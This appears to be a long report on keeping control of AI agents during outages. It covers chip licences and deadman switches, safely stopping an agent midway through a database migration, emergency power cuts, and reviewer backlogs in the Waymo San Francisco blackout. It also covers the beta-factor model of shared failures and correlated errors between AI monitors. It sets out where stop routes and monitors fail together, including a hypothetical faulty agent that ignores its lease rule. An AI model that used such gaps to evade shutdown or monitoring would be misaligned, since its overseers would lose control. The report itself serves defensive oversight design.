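Adding servers makes an outage less likely to halt the system, but it can also make a deliberate stop less reliable. If any one of three servers can renew a lease, two can fail without halting anything. However, a server that has lost contact with the others may not receive the engineer's order to stop, and will keep renewing. If each renewal needs two of the three, the system survives the loss of one server, and renewals end once two servers have received the order.

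### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build the lease into the chips that run AI, mainly to disable stolen or smuggled chips and to let governments halt dangerous projects. The same mechanism would also work for a chip's lawful owner in an outage.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips through a software update. A regulator signs a licence for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence has not been used before and starts counting down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at an assumed but realistic speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second.

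Chips could store several licences so that work continues uninterrupted. Ten of the example licences would keep a chip running for 77 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used the old licences before granting more.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. A block generates a random number and accepts only a signed licence that matches it, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Each licence adds to the block's allowance, each operation subtracts one, and the function stops when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie chose this deadman's switch design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Ten thousand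 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting a halted chip doesn't undo the stop. After a power cut, a data centre therefore needs new licences for every chip before it can resume work. Because the block counts operations instead of time, an idle chip keeps its allowance and could use it weeks later.

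These licences would be slow to stop anything. Petrie recommends making them last for days so that they outlast network failures, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 34,560 more actions on a two-day licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) offers a partial answer by combining slow online licensing with a fast limit that the chip enforces locally. The limit caps how much computing the agent can do but doesn't let anyone change their mind quickly.

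The signing keys are the largest shared dependency. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

A missed check-in could also limit a system instead of stopping it completely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours restricting what a chip can do after a missed check-in, so that it can keep operating in some form. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing chips down because a full shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. At a tenth of its normal speed, the example agent would take 72 actions an hour instead of 720. That gives people more time, but a single action could still delete a database.

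*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-enabled restrictions its lowest readiness rating, which covers technologies without a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the years needed to design new chips and replace old ones as a central unsolved problem. For now, an operator who wants a lease has to build it in software.

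### When stopping causes harm

Every design so far assumes that stopping is safe. Perez distinguishes four kinds of machine by how hard they are to stop.

An escalator is the simplest example. Anyone can see the danger and press the stop button, although a sudden stop can make people fall. Some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary stops.

Trained staff shut a chemical plant down in a fixed order, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. An automatic system of sensors and valves backs them up. That system is commonly fail-safe, so a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Its designers have to work out in advance which valves should spring open and which should spring shut.

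Even a good automatic shutdown leaves some dangers for people to handle. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms went off, and staff took them for a sign of a familiar, harmless fault. Toxic gas escaped and killed four workers. A lease has the same limit, because it responds only to lost contact and won't stop an agent that is doing something terrible while its connection is healthy.

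Railways have to coordinate a stop across a network. A stationary train endangers the one behind it, and passengers may be worse off in a smoke-filled tunnel than at the next station. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform.

AI agents, Perez's fourth kind, can combine all these difficulties. When an agent is stopped, someone has to close its outstanding tasks and instructions one by one. Stopping it may also leave other agents waiting for its results. Agents that control vehicles have the railway's problem too. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car's emergency manoeuvre can itself cause a collision if other drivers break the rules its software relies on.

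The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows a useful compromise. US regulators stopped new flights at once but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing", so that they could stop safely.

### An agent halfway through a database migration

When an agent is moving a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one, whether it can stop safely depends on how far it has got.

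| Stage | If the agent stops here | Safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying records while the old database serves everyone | The copy is incomplete, but the old database still works | Yes |
| Blocking new orders for a moment to copy the last changes | No data is lost, but the shop can't take orders | No, until someone lifts the block |
| Switching customers over in batches | A batch may be split, with new orders in both databases | Only between batches |
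| Running on the new database, with the old one kept | The shop works | Yes, if someone has checked the new data |
| Deleting the old database | Nobody can go back | Yes, if the new data is complete |

A website can often tolerate a half-finished software update because it can still answer requests while staff decide what to do. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) contrasts this with a robot running half of a new program for moving its arm. It recommends that such systems return automatically to the last state in the audit record. The third stage of the migration is more like the robot's situation, since every minute adds orders that someone will have to reconcile later.

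Carlucci and colleagues require, as a safety constraint, that no technical dependency prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. This would rule out some migrations altogether. If a dependency does prevent either one, the AI may not continue with safety-relevant actions until people have restored the ability to stop. An operator could meet this rule by splitting a migration into small batches that a program can quickly finish or reverse.

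The agent's lease can then allow time to finish a batch and reverse it. Suppose the lease lasts 10 minutes, each batch takes 3 minutes and reversing it takes 2. The agent should start a batch only if its lease has at least 5 minutes left. While renewals arrive every 2 minutes, it always has at least 8, so the rule never delays it. If renewals fail, the agent can start new batches for up to 5 minutes after the last renewal, and then it has to finish the current batch and wait. In research on driverless cars, the software similarly checks that a path to a safe stop always exists before it commits to a move.

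A faulty agent might ignore the rule and start a batch with a minute left. The lease would still cut it off on time, so a separate program has to clean up the unfinished batch. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback system that saves checkpoints, lists everything the agent has changed since the last one, and reverses each change where an opposite action exists. This works for a moved record but not for an email already sent to a customer.

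The clean-up program needs its own login because the agent's access has ended. It also needs the list of changes, which may be unavailable if the outage that stopped the renewals also affected the log. The program should therefore keep that list beside the database it has to repair. The agent's authority needs a fresh check before the agent resumes. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries, since the task may have changed while the agent was down.

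### Keeping the service going without the AI

Services that can't wait for the AI to come back need a fail-operational design, in which something else takes over the essential work. A second copy of the AI doesn't help if the operator stopped the first because the model was misbehaving, so the fallback has to be simpler and work without AI. For the shop, it could be a fixed program that records orders in one database and leaves everything else until later.

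Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe their users a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting urgent patients, authorising payments or supplying water. A minimum service is easier to build than a full replacement, but it still needs enough staff, current records and equipment that the same outage hasn't disabled. Where an agent controls a physical machine, Perez also wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone nearby can use without a password.

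Delaying irreversible actions makes every kind of stop safer. A bank can hold a transfer before settlement, and a storage system can keep deleted files recoverable. In Carlucci and colleagues' reconstruction, about 30 minutes pass between detecting a problem and reviewing it. If deletions took effect only after an hour, the reviewer would have about half an hour left to cancel the deletion of the branches. The delay also needs a safe default, because the hour could run out during an outage and the deletion go through before anyone had a chance to object. It would be better to pause the countdown while reviewers can't see the queue, except where waiting is dangerous.

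### Cutting the power

Cutting the power is a last resort. It works regardless of what the agent's software does, but it can also stop the monitors, the clean-up program and other customers' work. Perez adds that it may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Like any local stop, it doesn't stop copies of the agent running at other sites.

Asking the electricity company to disconnect a data centre usually won't stop its servers quickly. When the grid supply fails, batteries power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators can often run for a day or more on stored fuel. To stop the servers quickly, someone has to cut the power between them and the backup system.

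Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, mainly to protect firefighters and people in danger of electrocution. It disconnects the equipment in the room from both the grid and the batteries. Depending on the wiring, it may stop other equipment too, so staff should know in advance whether it covers one room or the whole building.

The button is also easy to press by mistake. A visitor may take it for the door release, or a contractor may knock it with a ladder. Operators fit covers and signs, but a button that is hard to press by accident may also be hard to find in a hurry. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

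Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. In a data centre, a controlled stop would mean refusing new work, saving the logs, shutting down the servers and then opening the power switches. If a network fault prevents the first three steps, staff can still open the switches.

Suddenly cutting power to the largest sites also affects the grid, because voltage and frequency rise when supply exceeds demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, described such a case in a January 2025 incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In July 2024, a faulty high-voltage line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres' own protection systems switched about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid to backup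 power. Grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. The disturbance was manageable, but NERC warned that larger losses could be more serious.

Those computers kept running on backup power. An emergency power-off would stop them, but the grid would lose their demand either way. The owner of a very large site should therefore agree on a shutdown procedure with the grid operator in advance. If the owner switched off 1,500 megawatts in ten equal blocks, one a minute, the last servers would stop nine minutes after the first, about as long as the ten-minute lease would have taken.

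## Human reviewers and operators during an outage

Whether to pause an agent, approve its next step or cut its power is often a person's decision. An engineer who has to make that decision about the agent that deleted the branches needs seven things:

| What the engineer needs | How an outage can remove it |
|---|---|
| Electricity | The engineer's screen and router go off, while generators keep the agent's data centre running |
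| A connection | The home broadband or the mobile network fails |
| A login | The identity provider is down |
| A working queue | The list of pending cases won't load, or shows old ones |
| Context | The logs of what the agent was doing are late or missing |
| A way to reach colleagues | Chat, email and phones all use the failed network |
| Authority to decide | Nobody can reach the manager who has to approve a shutdown |

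Losing just one of these can prevent a decision. An outage also tends to increase the number of decisions needed, because AI systems encounter unfamiliar conditions and request human help more often, and monitoring software raises more alerts.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from a remote human reviewer in unclear situations, and the car can reject that advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 reviewers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The reviewers respond to requests from the cars and don't watch them continuously.

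On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but sometimes they first sent a request to a human reviewer to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

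Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and reviewers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

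Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all were at dark traffic lights. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a local news report, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

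The backlog also took up emergency staff's time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers had to call Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension didn't move cars that were already stuck.

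Waymo's own facilities in the area lost power at about 3 PM, but the company mentions no failure at the reviewers' sites in its account. It lists four such sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The reviewers apparently kept their electricity, connections and logins. The power cut overwhelmed them because it caused hundreds of cars to send them similar questions.

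According to the same letter, a car that loses contact with the reviewers can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the power cut, the connection worked but the answers were late, and some cars waited in the road. The fallback apparently didn't cover late answers. A time limit on the answer, as well as on the connection, would fix this.

Reviewers may also have lacked context. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so clearing a jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if reviewers handle each request separately.

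Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's account partly supports him, since the cars could handle most dark traffic lights and the company took almost an hour to suspend rides after requests surged. But the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of the system's design, so management wasn't the only problem.

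Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars in such a region don't need to contact a reviewer at a dark light. The company in effect makes one decision for the whole fleet, so the number of requests no longer grows with the number of cars.

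This change removes a human check that Waymo once thought worth having. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually do without it. But when Senator Edward Markey asked how often human input changed a car's plan, Waymo gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the check prevented.

### How two busy hours create an 18-hour backlog

A short surge can delay decisions long after the outage ends. Two formulas give the size of the problem:

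backlog = (requests per hour − decisions per hour) × length of the surge

time to clear = backlog ÷ (decisions per hour − normal requests per hour)

Suppose a company's reviewers can decide 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 1,000. At 10:00, an outage triples the load to 3,000 an hour for two hours. The backlog grows by 1,800 an hour and reaches 3,600 at noon. The load then returns to normal, but the reviewers have only 200 decisions an hour to spare, so they don't clear the backlog until 6:00 the next morning, 18 hours later.

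If reviewers take requests in order, a request that arrives at noon waits three hours. Every request that arrives between 10:40 and midnight waits more than an hour. The queue handles 24,000 requests before it clears, and 18,000 of them arrive after the surge ends.

The result is worse if the outage also prevents reviewers from working:

| Reviewers able to work during the two hours | Backlog at noon | Time to clear it afterwards | Longest wait |
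|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 18 hours | 3 hours |
| Half | 4,800 | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| None | 6,000 | 30 hours | 5 hours |

The reviewers could try to keep up by working faster. If there are 100 of them, each normally has five minutes per decision. At 3,000 requests an hour, each would have two minutes, and probably less information than usual because the logs are late. They might approve many of the requests with little checking.

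### Waiting, refusing or approving

The company must decide what happens to the 3,600 requests its reviewers can't reach during the surge. Suppose 1% of them are harmful and a reviewer would catch every harmful one.

| Rule for unanswered requests | The 3,564 acceptable requests | The 36 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reviewer | Go ahead up to three hours late | Blocked |
| Refuse automatically | Blocked | Blocked |
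| Approve automatically | Go ahead at once | Go ahead at once |

**Waiting** preserves human judgement, and it works well if the AI can wait in a safe state. The agent can safely wait three hours to delete branches, but a car can't safely wait in an intersection.

**Automatic refusal** keeps the queue short and lets the AI look for another way to do its task, but an agent that repeats every refused request will put it back in the queue. Refusing a car's request to cross has the same result as making it wait, because the car stays where it is. The rule therefore needs to include a safe alternative, such as pulling over.

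**Automatic approval**, a fail-open rule for human review, keeps the service running but lets all 36 harmful requests through. The harm depends on what the requests are for, and ranges from the nuisance of 36 unwanted file edits to the deletion of 36 databases, which could ruin the company.

Applying one rule to every request is therefore a poor choice. If a fifth of the requests concern irreversible actions, reviewers would get 600 of those an hour during the surge, half of what they can handle. They could review those first, with no backlog, while the software refused or delayed most of the others. The software could also approve the easily reversible ones and save them for a later check. Waymo has also adopted some form of triage, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), though the company hasn't explained how it ranks problems.

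The one-hour delay on deletions would fail in this backlog, because the hour would run out for every deletion requested between 10:40 and midnight. Pausing the countdown during an outage wouldn't help, since the queue is working and the reviewers are behind. A deletion should take effect only after a reviewer has seen it.

### Engineers locked out by the network they had to repair

In October 2021, Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres, failed. Engadget reports that engineers couldn't connect to the affected servers, and that the loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate.

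Facebook had to send people to its data centres to fix the outage. Santosh Janardhan of Facebook said the sites are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even for someone inside. These protections against intruders are sensible, but they slowed the repair. An operator who plans to stop an AI by hand at a data centre would face the same obstacles.

An outage at the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers began on 8 July 2022, lasted 26 hours and cut off service to more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted from some of the company's routers while tidying up their settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing information reached the core routers, which crashed within minutes.

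Rogers had a separate management network for repairing its equipment, but that network relied on the core that had failed. Remote staff couldn't access the routers, so the company had to send people to them. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Staff also used Rogers' own mobile and internet services to talk to each other, so they couldn't communicate properly until the company sent out SIM cards from its competitors.

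Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because engineers couldn't initially read the routers' error logs and didn't know which of the several changes they had made that night to reverse. Most of the staff were presumably available and willing to work, but connection, context and communication had failed at the same time.

Rogers' risk-scoring algorithm had removed a human check before the outage. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers originally rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases succeeded, the algorithm lowered the sixth to low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. A company that relaxes human review of an AI agent after a run of successes could make the same mistake, because success on earlier tasks may be weak evidence of how the agent will do on a different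 one.

### Drone boats and office software

Operators may lose contact with an autonomous machine while their own offices work normally. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal US Navy documents, describes a test off the California coast in August 2025. A worldwide failure of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network disrupted communications with two dozen unmanned boats and halted the test for almost an hour. The Navy and SpaceX didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

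The boats drifted, which may be safe on a test range but wouldn't be in a busy shipping lane. Reuters doesn't report whether the Navy had designed them to stop when they lost contact. In earlier tests, in April 2025, Starlink had trouble keeping a solid connection when operators were controlling several vehicles, because of the amount of data involved. The connection can therefore get worse as more machines need attention.

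Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a good reason to use Starlink, but it doesn't rule out a backup. The backup would only need to carry short orders such as "return" or "hold position", not video from every boat.

Staff who review an AI's actions may also depend on ordinary office software. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft had problems in North America with Teams, its chat and meeting service. According to *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026), the company reported that service was restored at 9:09 AM Pacific time. At 9:54 AM, it announced that it was investigating what appeared to be a separate fault in Exchange Online, which runs customers' email. Exchange Online was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes, according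 to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot 365 among the services affected, and OpenAI and Anthropic among the users. Haranas doesn't specify which functions either AI company lost. The list isn't evidence that safety review stopped at either company, since they may use other tools for it.

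At a company that relied on these services, an alert sent only by email might not have arrived, and a reviewer might have been unable to ask a colleague for a second opinion or open emergency instructions stored in SharePoint. An agent that didn't use email could have kept working. Outlook and Teams are also poor backups for each other, because both had problems on the same day.

### Preparing people for an outage

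**Separate communications** would have helped Rogers most. After the outage, Rogers built a management network physically separate from the one that carries customers' traffic. It also bought backup links from other providers for its operations centre and other critical sites, and gave its incident staff backup communications from outside companies. Xona Partners judged these and Rogers' other measures satisfactory.

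A backup has to be independent of the main system in practice. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted every departing flight in the country for more than four hours after a router flooded other routers on its network. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that the agency's backup communications ran on that same network. Two telephone companies can likewise share a cable or a mast. An AI company should find out which routes its backup uses and keep essential phone numbers on paper.

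**Reviewers in other regions** protect against the loss of one office. If one of Waymo's four sites fails, its work automatically passes to the others. But a backlog still formed in December 2025 because the surge was too large for all the reviewers combined. Sites that share a login system or queue can also fail together.

Extra reviewers help most when they raise total reviewing capacity. If the company in the queue example could call in enough people at noon to decide another 300 requests an hour, it would have 500 decisions an hour to spare instead of 200, and the backlog would clear in 7 hours 12 minutes instead of 18 hours. The extra reviewers would need training beforehand. Waymo, for example, sends each request only to someone certified for that type. KQED reports that in March 2026, Waymo representatives told the city they had improved staffing for major incidents but couldn't give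 the number of additional people.

Agreeing in advance on who has authority saves the time people would otherwise spend looking for someone to decide. During the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). SFMTA reports that in an earlier incident, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

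A written rule could let the person on shift act alone. In the queue example, it could authorise the shift leader to pause non-essential agents as soon as the backlog reaches 600 requests, which would happen 20 minutes into the surge. If the pause brought the load back to normal, the reviewers would catch up in three hours. The rule will sometimes cause an unnecessary pause, but a pause is easy to reverse if the agents stop in a safe state. The shift leader also needs a way to pause the agents during an outage, such as an emergency account that works when the usual login doesn't.

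Some decisions can come even earlier. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets. The following week, it announced a pause before a storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Passengers lost their rides, but parked cars don't block streets or need help. Substation fires can't be forecast, so a company also needs a rule that takes effect once trouble starts.

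**Rehearsed manual procedures** are for when the usual tools are unavailable. Xona Partners recommends that telecoms companies practise for network failures. San Francisco wants the state to require driverless-car companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to consult the city about them. The companies would also have to test the plans in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, and in road exercises if a public agency asks for them.

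Talking through a scenario can reveal that two people each expect the other to order a shutdown, but it is less likely to reveal that a door won't open or a backup phone has no signal. Staff have to use the real equipment to find those problems, preferably with the normal chat, logs and login system turned off. A drill for the coding agent could require the engineer to find the right machine from a printed list, reach a colleague by backup phone and stop a test copy of the agent within a set time.

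Manual procedures work better for stopping an AI than for supervising it at full speed. The company's 100 reviewers spend five minutes on each decision and can only just keep up on a normal day with all their tools. If they have to phone each other and copy details by hand, they will handle far fewer requests, so the plan should cut the AI's workload before people take over the checks.

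## Whether spreading AI across sites, regions and clouds removes shared failures

To guard against these outages, a company can put a second monitor, log store or stop route in another data centre, region or provider's cloud. The protection this adds depends on how often one fault disables both the original and the backup.

### What a shared cause does to a backup

Two ways to stop an agent are deleting its API key and terminating its machine. If each fails 1% of the times someone needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%.

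Safety engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each route's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every route at once, and the remaining 1 − β are the route's own. If p is the chance that one route fails, then approximately:

chance that both fail = [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times worse than independence. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures, so adding a third route hardly helps:

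| Stop routes | Total failures per 100,000 attempts, if independent | Total failures per 100,000 attempts, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 |

The last figure is probably too pessimistic, because in this model a shared fault always disables every route. A login outage might block the first two routes but leave a stop flag in storage working. A risk-analysis handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a more detailed method that gives separate probabilities for losing exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. That method needs records of past shared failures, and the NRC considers the simpler model useful when these are scarce or missing.

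Improving each route separately doesn't help much either. If engineers removed half of each route's own faults, each route would fail on only 0.55% of occasions, but both would still fail together on 0.102%. β would rise from 10% to 18%, although shared faults would be no more common.

### Where values of β come from

Industry gets its values of β from expert judgement, checklists or failure records, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. One checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades a system on eight factors and converts the total score into a β between 0.1% and 30%. Physical separation is one of the eight, but it carries less weight than operating procedures. For a system with the worst grade on every factor, improving only separation to the best grade would lower β from 30% to 25%.

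The 37-question checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 produces values of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make a safety decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts, such as valves, that carry out the decision. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary.

Failure records can give much higher values. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They arrived at values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain kinds of equipment.

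Separation seems to help in nuclear plants. The NRC counted 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and a preliminary review found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The true share may be higher, because the database records events unit by unit, which makes events that crossed units easy to miss.

An AI company shouldn't use any of these numbers for its own systems. They come mostly from valves, pumps and detectors, which don't all receive the same software update within seconds, as servers can. Fleming's model was also meant for identical components, whereas shutdown methods such as deleting a key and terminating a machine are very different. Measuring β for AI oversight would require records of many failed stop commands, silent monitors and lost alerts, but companies publish only occasional postmortems.

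Testing can't easily provide the missing evidence. To be 95% confident that two stop routes fail together on fewer than 0.01% of occasions, a company would need about 30,000 tests without a joint failure, which would take 577 years at one test a week. Automated tests could run far more often, but most would take place on ordinary days, when the shared fault is absent. Until there is better evidence, it is more sensible to try a range of values for β. In the example, a β of 1% doubles the chance of losing both routes, and 20% makes it about 21 times as high.

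### Separate programmers, same mistakes

One defence against shared design faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The operator runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The case for this method depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 accepted programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California, on the same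 million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

One shared mistake concerned a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately can make mistakes in the same place. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the distance between the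 teams hadn't prevented any of them.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not carry over to other software. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli went further in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need.

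Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that the technique has become attractive again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. But if one AI model writes all the versions, they may vary less than versions written by 27 students.

### Monitors that miss the same things

Using one AI model to check another also relies on the two making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model grading others tended to overrate those weaker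 than itself because it accepted the mistakes they had in common.

Adding more models gives diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula turns this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

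independent votes = number of models ÷ [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors]

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. Kohli accounted for the disagreement on each item and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy.

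Recent models from rival companies also make overlapping errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

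A correlation of this kind can be turned into an estimate of what two monitors would both miss. If their miss rates are p and q and the correlation is r:

both miss = p × q + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

This example assumes that the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. The miss rates below are invented, but Hossain and colleagues measured the correlations in the second and third rows.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Harmful actions that both miss |
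|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Another company's leading model | 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| A small open-weight model | 30% | 0.07 | 4% |
| The same model in another region | 10% | Close to 1 | Nearly 10% |

In this example, the weaker model is a better partner than a second leading model, even though it misses three times as many actions on its own. It would probably raise more false alarms, which would interrupt the agent more often if either monitor can block an action. Majority voting can favour the leading models instead. On one of the two datasets, the three leading models voting together were right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a larger group that included the small models. Both correlations come from judging written responses and could be quite different for judging an agent's commands.

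A copy of the same monitor in another region is worth having in case of power cuts, but it adds almost no protection against errors in the monitor's judgement.

### One update on three clouds

The monitoring company Datadog had separated its systems more carefully than most companies, but all five of its regions failed within the same hour on 8 March 2023. The regions ran on three cloud providers and had no direct connections to each other and no shared control plane. Datadog also rolled out software changes in stages, starting with test systems, then one part of its smallest region, and waiting between a week and a month before each further step.

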